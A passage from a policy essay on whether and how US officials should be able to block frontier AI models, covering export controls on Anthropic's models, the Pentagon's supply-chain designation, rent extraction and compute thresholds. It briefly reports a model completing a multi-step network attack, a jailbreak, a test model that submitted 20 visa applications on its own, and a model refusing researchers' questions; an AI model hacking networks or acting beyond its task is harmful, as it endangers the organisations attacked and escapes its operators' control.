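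The arrangement also differs from a real licence in that a developer may go ahead unless an official objects, which is better for the developer than having to wait for approval. But a licensing law would normally also set the standard a developer must meet, limit how long the decision may take and provide a way to challenge a refusal, and the present arrangement does none of these.

### The case for giving government no veto

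Some experts think government should be able to test models and help people prepare for them, but not block them. Dean Ball, a former senior AI adviser in the White House science office, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar and adjunct fellow at Cato, set out such a plan a month before the executive order. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that developers voluntarily give CAISI access to models with new capabilities two or three weeks before general release.

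If CAISI's tests showed that a model threatened, say, hospitals and local election offices, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on a federal cyber response fund to help governments and businesses find weak points, analyse malware and protect their networks. The developer would still decide when to release the model.

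This plan leaves officials some discretion, since they have to judge what is "likely" and "imminent". But they would be deciding whether to help potential victims, so a developer would have little reason to offer them favours. The plan also relies on objective, publicly disclosed evaluations, whereas the executive order made the test classified.

Three weeks may not be enough time for vulnerable organizations to prepare. Ball and Frazier cite a British test in which Mythos completed, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. They worry that small businesses and local governments lack the skills to defend themselves against such a tool. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching them. The plan would also help less against biological weapons,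 because the human body's vulnerabilities cannot be fixed in three weeks. Its only means of pressing a developer that refuses to take part is public embarrassment.

Ball and Frazier also argue that the president probably cannot force developers to submit models for vetting, because none of the likely statutes fits. The Defense Production Act lets the government give its defence contracts priority, pay for the production of critical goods and gather information from industry, normally by taking testimony or inspecting a company's books and property. Compelling a company to hand over a model does not fit neatly into any of these powers. The president could use two other statutes, on economic emergencies and communications, only by reading them in ways that courts would probably reject.

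They were writing about compulsory vetting, and they may well be right about it. But their list omitted export controls, which Commerce used five weeks later to shut down a model altogether. It is hard to establish from a search of the statutes that the executive lacks a power, because officials may find it in a statute nobody had thought to check.

Others, including the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, would rely on liability, and the administration has moved towards this approach as well. A company that expects to pay for the harm its model does has a reason to hold back a dangerous one, and no official has to approve anything. Courts decide liability after harm occurs, under law that applies to every developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites.

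Existing law may not deliver that. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. If an agent broke into a hospital's network while doing an unrelated task, the hospital might blame the developer of the model, the firm that built the agent or the customer who set the task, and each could blame the others. Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the cost of a catastrophe.

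Liability also leaves room for official discretion when the government brings the case. The Justice Department now has an AI task force that can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation, seek charges or finalise a settlement, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This may keep cases consistent, but it also gives a few appointees a chance to influence which companies face prosecution. Private lawsuits are safer in this respect because officials do not choose the defendants.

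Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers an advisory role for government. Officials could test a model and warn the developer or the public, but the developer would decide what to do. This would use the government's expertise without giving officials an approval they could trade for something in return. But it works only if the advisers have no stronger powers to use when a developer ignores them. CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, so a developer that receives advice from one has to consider what the other might do.

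### What officials can do if Congress does nothing

Within two months this spring and summer, officials obstructed or delayed access to models from two companies three times, without any statute on unsafe AI. They gave reasons when they chose to, and mostly in private. A narrow statute would at least have named the dangers that count and required officials to show that one of them was present. Refusing to legislate therefore leaves officials with more discretion than a narrow statute would, although opponents of a veto often treat a vote against new legislation as a vote against the power to block.

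A serious counterargument is that officials may use a legally doubtful power sparingly because they could lose it in court, whereas a clear statute would make blocking routine. The Defense Production Act's allocation power has long gone unused, which gives this some support. But doubts about its power under export law did not stop Commerce from acting in June, and the limits of that power remain about as unclear as before.

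A narrow statute would reduce discretion only if it also restricted the older powers. If Congress created a tightly defined blocking power and left export law as it is, officials could use whichever had the less demanding requirements. The Center for American Progress would address this by requiring disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whenever an administration restricts a model, "regardless of the authority used".

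Those who want no veto at all face the same problem. They would need Congress to pass a law that stops Commerce from using export controls to shut down hosted models. Cato's call for limits on government is closer to this than the voluntary and advisory plans, which leave the existing powers in place.

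## How selective blocking can be used to extract favours

Rent extraction means obtaining payments or concessions by threatening to use public power. An official who is free to block one AI developer and spare another could do this. Fred McChesney, a law professor and economist, developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s.

In economics, a rent is income above what a business needs to stay in its present line of work. Economists following George Stigler explained much regulation by the rents that governments create, for instance by limiting competition so that established firms can charge more. McChesney added to this work in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, arguing that officials can also threaten the rents a business already earns and collect something for not carrying out the threat. As Sidak summarises the argument in *The Petty Larceny of the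 Police Power*, officials take part of the wealth that they "forbear from expropriating altogether". According to a review published by the Independent Institute, McChesney's main complaint about the older theory was that it treated politicians as passive brokers who wait for an industry to approach them.

Suppose a health inspector hints that he will fail a clean restaurant unless he eats there free. The owner feeds him, and the city's files show that a clean restaurant passed. When such a threat works, it leaves very little evidence, because the official gets the favour in return for not carrying it out.

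In their work on socialist economies, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue that officials may prefer shortages, because officials keep the bribes that shortages bring, while official profits go to the state. By the same reasoning, a corrupt official might want the approval of AI models to be slow. In *Corruption* (1993), Shleifer and Vishny add that corruption is worst under weak governments that do not control their own agencies. If a business needs the goodwill of several offices and each sets its own price, the total can be higher than a single office would charge. A US developer has to consider the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission, among others.

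In the cases below, officials wanted contract terms, revenue for the Treasury and "cooperation". The cases don't show any official taking money for himself. McChesney's mechanism also works for these demands, since it needs only a threat and something the official wants.

### How much a threat is worth

The most that a developer would give up to avoid a block can be written as a formula:

leverage = (chance of a block if the developer refuses − chance of a block if it agrees) × loss from a block

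A developer that refuses an official's demand risks having its model blocked. If it agrees, it still runs some risk, because the official may block the model anyway. On average, the developer gains from agreeing the difference between these two probabilities multiplied by the loss a block would cause. If the demand costs less than that, a developer that cares only about money will accept it.

Suppose a developer earns revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day, and a fifth of that depends on a model an official can block. A 19-day block, about as long as Fable 5 was offline, would cost the developer about $490 million. (*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days.) If refusing the official a favour makes the chance of a block 60% and agreeing makes it 10%, refusing adds half of $490 million, or about $245 million,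 to the developer's expected loss, and that amount is the official's leverage. The percentages in this example are illustrative, not estimates of how any real official would behave.

| Situation | Chance of a block if it refuses | Chance if it agrees | Loss | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19-day block | 60% | 10% | $490 million | $245 million |
| Block limited to seven days | 60% | 10% | $180 million | $90 million |
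| The official often breaks promises | 60% | 40% | $490 million | $98 million |
| The decision ignores the demand | 30% | 30% | $490 million | $0 |

The calculation does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A developer certain that its model was safe could still rationally give up something worth $200 million if it thought the official would otherwise block the model.

A seven-day limit on a blocking order gives the official less leverage because the developer loses less, provided that the official cannot issue another order on the eighth day. If an official's promises are unreliable, a developer will also offer less for each one, but the official can come back and ask again. Lutnick kept the right to restore the June order, so Anthropic has a reason to keep him content for as long as that right lasts.

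A rule removes an official's leverage over a developer if it requires him to make the same decision whether or not the developer does him a favour. A rule that is strict on paper may not achieve this, because the official may still be able to punish a developer who refuses by delaying the paperwork or using a different statute with looser conditions.

Besides losing sales, a blocked company may lose customers for good and scare off investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the next day Emil Michael of the Pentagon said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares, which had opened at $111.50, were by then trading near $88, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They were already falling, and nothing shows that Michael's remarks made the fall worse. But now that the shares are publicly traded, an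 official can harm Anthropic just by talking about it. Government pressure can also win a company sympathy. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report a surge in public adoption of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, after the administration acted against the company.

### Safety conditions and unrelated favours

The threat of a block is useful when an official uses it to get a dangerous model fixed. If a block were equally likely whether or not the developer fixed the flaw, the law would give the developer no reason to fix it. But the law should prevent officials from using the threat to get anything else from the developer.

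A safety condition reduces the danger that justifies the block, while a favour gives the official something else he wants. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the model would be less dangerous if the developer complied. If a model helps people break into hospital networks, a better filter would reduce that danger, but a cheaper contract for the army would not. Another way is to ask whether officials would make the same demand of a different developer whose model had the same flaw.

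Some conditions fall in between. Early access to a company's future models helps government testers find dangers, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the current one. Fable 5 returned on terms that included both a promise of early access and a real repair. An honest official might well ask for both, but so might an official who was using the company's losses from the shutdown as leverage.

A record of an official making a threat is enough to prove the threat. Proving an exchange also requires showing that the company gave something up and that the official held back because of it.

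### Chip licences for a share of the revenue

The best-documented exchange concerned AI chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Commerce later sent the same kind of letter to Anthropic, and a law firm's analysis on Mondaq mentions the Nvidia letters as a precedent. AMD, a smaller rival, faced the same requirement for a similar chip. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences, but none arrived for several weeks. In August, after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump, Commerce began issuing them, and both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said publicly that he had first asked for 20%.

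The president described this bargain himself, so there is no need to infer it from circumstances. The payment also fails the test for a safety condition. If the H20 was too dangerous for China to have, giving the Treasury 15% of the price did not make it safer, and if it was harmless, the companies should not have needed a licence. Officials argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Those are reasons to grant the licence, but they do not explain the payment.

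Given the July assurance, officials may have decided to allow the sales on policy grounds and asked for money only afterwards, in which case the companies paid for approval they would have received anyway. McChesney's theory covers this case too, because an official who does not intend to carry out a threat can still extract payment if the company is unsure whether the threat is real.

The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies best placed to sue were the ones that wanted the licences. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the US government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia's H20 sales in China stayed small, partly because the Chinese government discouraged them, so the US government probably collected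 little.

The next deal was larger and more open. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. The following month the administration published rules for reviewing those licences case by case and imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan would pass through the United States on their way to China, and the tariff would apply when they entered. Taxing imports probably gets round the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The tariff also replaced a privately agreed percentage with a published charge that every seller of those chips must pay, which leaves less to bargain over.

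Commerce still decides each licence, however, and it can ask for other things. The same is true of the 132-page rule it published in November 2026, which requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. The rule's terms are public, but exporters still need an official's approval.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

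The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The military had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two because it thought Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either use.

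On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

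Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes.

The designation did not block Claude, which anyone else could still buy. It is useful evidence because the demand, the threat and the deadline are all on record, which is rare. Hegseth threatened Anthropic to get contract terms and carried out the threat when the company refused, so no exchange took place.

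Michael argues that Anthropic's terms of service are themselves the danger, in which case the demand addressed the risk rather than seeking a favour. He said in November that the company does not allow battlefield management or weapons development, and that a supplier that weapons makers cannot use is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. His list is longer than the two restrictions over which the talks broke down. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the general case that a supplier that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it means no harm. That is a sound reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

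Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under each statute go to a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She remarked that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Her order left the Pentagon free to do so (Lin, 2026).

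Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had violated the statute he relied on in her court. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Lin pointed out that the government, by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, had treated Anthropic as essential to national security days before Hegseth called the company a danger. Immediately after the measures, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and telling the company "we are very close here". The government was expected to fight the ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

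The government won the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Hegseth's judgment only had to be reasonable, and that the court resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied on an occasion when Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

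Anthropic won in California partly because the statute there applies under narrower conditions, and lost in Washington under a broader one. Either statute lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts, so the government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it. The Washington majority's reading also gives officials a great deal of leverage. If a supplier's conditions can count as the risk, refusing the Pentagon's terms helps meet the legal test for punishing the refusal.

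Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

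Congress could also end this form of leverage with a narrow rule. A defence bill under discussion in July would have prohibited designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing before Lin. Under such a rule, a company that refused the Pentagon's terms would risk losing the contract but not its business with contractors.

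### Emil Michael's warning

In October 2026 the Pentagon's Emil Michael told The Information, a technology news site, that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The site headlined its report *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Michael also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department, among many other tools. He gave the June order as an example. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his account that Anthropic refused to pull back a model after the government learned of a jailbreak, and that "within two hours" it was under export controls.

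Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, where he handles relations with AI developers and their incident reporting. He also negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Amodei from December to March, and wrote the memorandum defending the designation. So the official who most wanted different contract terms from Anthropic now also speaks for the government about when a developer has failed to cooperate on safety. He may keep these roles separate, but a developer negotiating with him cannot be sure that he does.

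Michael did not define "cooperate". He may have meant repairing dangerous flaws and reporting incidents, an aim few people would object to. His example was a jailbreak, and he promised that the president would act urgently if there were ever "a real issue", which sounds like a safety condition. But the word could equally cover giving the Pentagon the contract terms it wants.

The administration had already described the June order partly as a response to Anthropic's attitude, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A developer's attitude can be relevant, because a developer that dismisses a warning is more likely to leave the next flaw unfixed. But attitude is much harder to verify than a flaw, and an official who is annoyed for some other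 reason can always call a company reckless.

The Cato Institute interprets the warning as possible jawboning, in which officials threaten sanctions to obtain agreements they have no legal power to demand. It objects that the executive does not have to meet set criteria, publish its reasons or offer an appeal. Its further claim that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts goes too far, since Anthropic did so against the Pentagon and won one of its two cases. But Judge Lin could draw on officials' public statements, months of emails and a memorandum, and a developer that received only a phone call would have much less evidence to present.

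Michael's statement is proof of a threat, but it does not show that any company has since given him something it would otherwise have withheld.

### Compliance that nobody sees

The public knows about the Pentagon's ultimatum because Anthropic refused it. A company that had accepted would probably have announced a new contract, and nobody outside would have learned about the ultimatum. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often officials make such demands, and they overrepresent companies willing to refuse.

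By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, but not from Anthropic, as Harris and Cho note. Some of these companies may have had no objection to the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had. Others may have had concerns but kept quiet after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic, and the list of signatories is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

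Anthropic itself was less combative in June. It chose to work with Commerce on the export order rather than challenge it in court, although lawyers seriously doubted that the order was legal. With two models offline and losses growing every day, a lawsuit may have looked more expensive than cooperating.

Court records also hint at other companies' caution. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases, lists supporting briefs for March that include one from employees of OpenAI and Google "in Their Personal Capacities" and others from trade associations. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears there under its own name. A company has many reasons to stay out of a competitor's lawsuit, so this is weak evidence of fear, but their absence would still suit an official who wanted to discourage opposition.

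AI can become less safe when developers silently comply. Seventeen former national security officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, told the appeals court in October that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A developer that sees a competitor punished for keeping a restriction may quietly drop its own. Officials defend this power on security grounds, but it would then have removed a precaution without any public record.

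### Rivals who invite action

A block on one company's model is worth money to its competitors, because customers who lose access need a replacement, usually the same day. An official therefore has a second potential source of favours, since a rival might offer something for the block while the target offers something to prevent it. Both McChesney's theory and Stigler's apply here, because the same threat takes income from one firm and creates it for another.

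Competitors can exploit selective blocking without bribing anybody. They can test each other's models, find a jailbreak and report it to the official most likely to react. The report may be true, and rival developers are some of the few organisations with the skill to find such flaws, so a government that ignored their reports would miss real dangers. An official can use such a report safely if he checks it and applies the same test to the informant's own models.

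No public evidence shows that a competitor invited the June order. Amazon, whose warning preceded the order, sells its own AI models, but as an investor in Anthropic it would share in the losses. In October, Michael criticised companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals do not do it first. These companies are asking for a general limit that would bind them too. Established firms may shape such rules to suit themselves, but asking for a general limit is different from asking an official to act against one named competitor.

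Selective action against a company may also fail to help its rivals. If Harris and Cho are right about the surge in Claude's popularity, some of Anthropic's competitors would have been better off if the administration had left Anthropic alone.

### Does bargaining get flaws fixed faster?

Defenders of discretion can answer that an official who is free to bargain gets results quickly. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier and got the restrictions lifted in only 18 days. Lin took more than five months to reach a final ruling on the Pentagon's measures, and the appeals court in Washington took six and a half, during which a dangerous model could do a lot of harm.

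The comparison makes bargaining look somewhat better than it is. Judge Lin issued her preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, so a court can give a temporary answer about as quickly as Commerce and Anthropic reached a deal. But an injunction doesn't repair anything. Lin had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, and no judge could have designed a classifier. Direct talks between engineers and officials are almost certainly better than a lawsuit for getting a known flaw fixed.

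Bargaining can also be slow. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months and never agreed. Anthropic could accept a better filter without giving up anything it cared about, but it saw the Pentagon's terms as contrary to its founding purpose. If this contrast holds more widely, bargaining is fast mainly when officials ask for a fix the developer is willing to make, and they need little discretion to ask for that.

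The cost of the shutdown also contributed to the speed of the repair in June. Anthropic would have wanted Fable 5 back just as badly under a law that required officials to name the flaw and lift the block once independent tests showed that the repair worked. Such a law would have kept most of the pressure to fix the classifier but given officials much less opportunity to ask for anything else while the model was offline.

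A law of this kind would still cause problems when officials cannot yet say exactly what is wrong with a model. They might need to stop it first and work out a repair with its developer afterwards, and a list of acceptable conditions written years earlier could get in their way. The law could instead let them negotiate any repair but require them to publish what they asked for and how it reduces the danger. An official who wants only the repair would lose very little by writing his conditions down, though some technical details would have to stay secret for a time so that nobody could use them to attack the model.

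## What fixed rules get wrong, and the case for discretion

A law that names dangers in advance works only if its drafters know which dangers to name, and drafters of AI laws are writing about models that nobody has built yet. Amodei now wants a law that names four risks, but in 2023 and 2024 he thought it was too early for one. He saw a high risk that legislators would create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important dangers, so Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. Supporters of discretion can reply that legislators will always have this problem. An official with broad power can respond to the dangers of a particular model even if Congress did not foresee them.

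### When a rule is worth the cost of writing it

Before anybody can apply a law, someone has to work out what it requires. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, treats the choice between rules and standards largely as a choice of when to do that work. Whoever writes a rule does it in advance, which makes the rule harder to create but easier to use. A standard is easier to create, but everyone who has to obey or enforce it must work out what it means.

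Traffic engineers have to study a road before they set a speed limit, but after that any driver can read the sign. A law against driving "unreasonably fast" is quick to write, but drivers, police officers and judges then have to decide how fast that is on a wet night.

A rule therefore pays off when many similar cases come up. It is cheaper overall if

number of similar cases × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

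Suppose, using invented figures, that a precise rule about hacking ability costs $30 million more to write than a standard of "unreasonable risk", because it requires designing tests and finding out which scores correspond to real harm. If the rule saves officials and developers $2 million in expert argument per model release, it breaks even after 15 releases. Thousands of drivers may pass a speed sign in a day, but only a few companies release frontier models, so 15 releases could easily take a year. If models gain an ability that the tests do not measure during that year, the agency has to pay for new tests before the old ones have recovered their cost.

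Rules for frontier models seem hard to write. OpenAI published a blueprint for regulation eight days before Amodei's essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the blueprint covers overriding state law in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set thresholds or who should assess them. That may be because OpenAI cared more about state law. But if a company with its expertise left those parts mostly unwritten, Congress is unlikely to find them easy to write.

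The small number of developers also weakens a common argument for rules. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can find out cheaply what it requires. That expense matters a great deal for motorists, but a company that trains frontier models can afford lawyers to advise it on what "unreasonable" means.

But those lawyers can't predict what a particular Secretary of Commerce will decide, and the company has to pay for the training before it finds out. The calculation above also leaves out favouritism. An official who deals with only five companies knows who runs each of them and what each could offer him. So discretion is easiest to abuse in an industry with few companies, which is also where rules are least economical.

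A standard can become more predictable with use. If an agency publishes its reasons for blocking one model, other developers can avoid the same fault. The June order against Anthropic gave them little to learn from, because Commerce imposed and lifted it within three weeks without publishing a finding. A broad power lets officials reverse a decision as quickly as they make it, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach "volatile".

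### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and gaming

A rule needs a condition that people can check, so its drafters often choose something that tends to accompany the danger instead of the danger itself. For AI, they often choose the amount of computation used in training, because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. The match is never exact, so a rule can be over-inclusive, covering harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. A compute threshold could catch an enormous model that only forecasts the weather and miss a small one trained to design toxins.

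Kaplow warns against blaming this on rules as such, because how detailed a law is doesn't depend on when someone decides its content. Legislators can write a rule with many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. One remedy for a crude rule is therefore a more detailed rule. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on frontier AI, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest exempting some developers outright and giving others lighter duties. If their terms are exact, these exemptions give officials no new discretion.

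Weil and colleagues also suggest a process for exempting individual models from the rules, for instance when a model has been in use for months without contributing to the risk. If the exemption follows automatically from a formula, officials have almost nothing to decide. But if they must review each request and weigh several factors, they have nearly as much discretion as under a licensing system, and a developer has nearly as much reason to keep them happy.

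Companies can also change their behaviour to stay outside a rule. A developer facing a limit of 10^25 FLOP could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24. It could also train a large model, keep it for internal use and sell only a smaller model trained on its answers, in which case the law would reach the large model only if it covered internal use. Weil and colleagues think training compute is harder to game than most measures, but they see smaller models trained this way as a real obstacle. Neither tactic would help the developer much under a standard such as "unreasonable risk", because the government could still block the model it sold if that model was dangerous.

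Legislatures sometimes prevent loopholes by deliberately making a law too broad. Frank Remington's *Discretionary Justice*, a review of the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's 1969 book of the same name, gives the example of American gambling laws. Legislators wrote them broadly so that commercial gamblers couldn't evade them, and expected the police to leave social gambling alone. But everyone who plays cards for money then depends on the goodwill of the police. A very low compute threshold that officials could waive would put many AI developers in a similar position.

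### How a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C ÷ r^t FLOP after t years. The table applies this formula to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP when Congress passes the law.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
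|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a developer could after two years match the model that first worried Congress with a ninth of the computation. If it becomes six times more efficient each year, the developer would need a thirty-sixth. A model trained with either amount would not be covered if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations.

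Nobody knows the rate precisely. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% range: 5 to 14 months). That is a fall of about 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). The rate may have changed since 2023. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and the computation needed for dangerous abilities may fall at a different rate. A sixfold yearly fall is a pessimistic case slightly outside their range, but a careful legislator might still plan for it.

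Training compute can also become less informative because developers let models do more computation while answering. Weil and colleagues give this as one reason any threshold will eventually become obsolete. They add that the final version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill the governor vetoed, had no way to update its definitions except to adjust for inflation.

Revising the threshold on a schedule would only partly solve this problem. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to review at least once a year which developers the law covers. Just before an annual review, a developer could reach the original ability with a third of the threshold if the amount needed falls threefold a year, or a sixth if it falls sixfold. If the agency needs another six months to change the threshold, about a fifth or a fifteenth would be enough. The agency could set the threshold low enough to last until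 the next revision, but the law would then cover more harmless models.

Congress could instead lower the threshold automatically, say by two-thirds every January. No official would have any discretion, but Congress would have to guess the rate correctly. If the computation needed fell only 1.8-fold a year, the threshold would be more than four times too low after three years.

An agency that revises the threshold also has to know the threshold's purpose. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computation to achieve. But if the concern is the most advanced models, it should rise as the leading developers use more computation. Weil and colleagues want the legislature to settle this in a purpose clause. The clause could require that updated thresholds cover only the most advanced models in at least one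 domain and models that "materially and substantially increase" a named risk.

An agency bound by such a clause still has discretion, but uses it to choose a number that applies to every developer. That choice is much harder to trade for favours than a decision about one company's model. But because the industry has so few developers, an official could still choose a number that only one of them exceeds.

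A capability threshold avoids most of these problems because it is based on what a model can do. A law could forbid the release of any model that completes a specified attack on a test network more than half the time, however little computation went into training it. Weil and colleagues would use compute as an initial filter and test only the models above it. That keeps testing affordable, but a dangerous model below the filter would never be tested, so an agency would still have to keep lowering the filter.

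Capability thresholds also bring back some discretion, because testers have to choose the tasks, decide how many attempts the model gets and judge when a test has become too easy. They have less opportunity to favour anyone if they make these choices before they know which company's model they will test. A test can also go wrong in ways that a count of operations can't.

### Dangers missing from the list

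Updating a threshold doesn't help with a danger that the drafters never considered. AI hacking suddenly became urgent in 2026, and Amodei says the danger is now undeniable. But when he recalls what was clear to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, he names biological weapons and AI systems that misbehave on their own. A statute written then and limited to those two dangers might have given officials no power over Claude Mythos Preview.

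That probably overstates the case against lists. Hacking was already a known danger in 2023, and a careful drafter would have included it. It was difficult to predict when models would become good enough at hacking to matter, but drafters can list the right dangers without knowing when they will arrive. A law that named hacking in 2024 would therefore have covered Mythos.

Officials moved faster than Congress, which has still not given them a power to block unsafe models. Within ten weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in early April, the president had ordered a classified test of hacking ability and the Commerce Department had shut down two newer models. But the president's order covers only hacking, although he could also have asked for tests of biological risk. Broad authority lets officials respond to a new danger but doesn't require them to look for others.

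Amodei expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from autonomous AI after that. His four named risks cover both, but Congress would have to amend the law to cover a fifth, and he doubts it would act quickly. He opens his essay by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He also thinks the most powerful systems may one day need stricter measures than he now proposes, but he doesn't want to put those measures into law yet.

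His essay describes dangers outside the four risks, including AI that works out the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Leaving that danger out is easy to defend, because he is worried largely about what governments might do with such a system, and a government that wanted one would be unlikely to block it. Limits on the government itself make more sense for that danger.

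The case for a broader power is strongest for open-weight models. If the law omits a danger, Congress can amend it later and officials can then withdraw a hosted model, but they can't withdraw a model whose weights are already public. A broader power would let officials stop the release while they examine an unfamiliar danger.

Drafters can make a list more flexible by using broad headings. "Loss of control" would probably cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's network, and might cover the Anthropic test model that submitted 20 visa applications. Broader headings also give officials more freedom to decide what falls under them.

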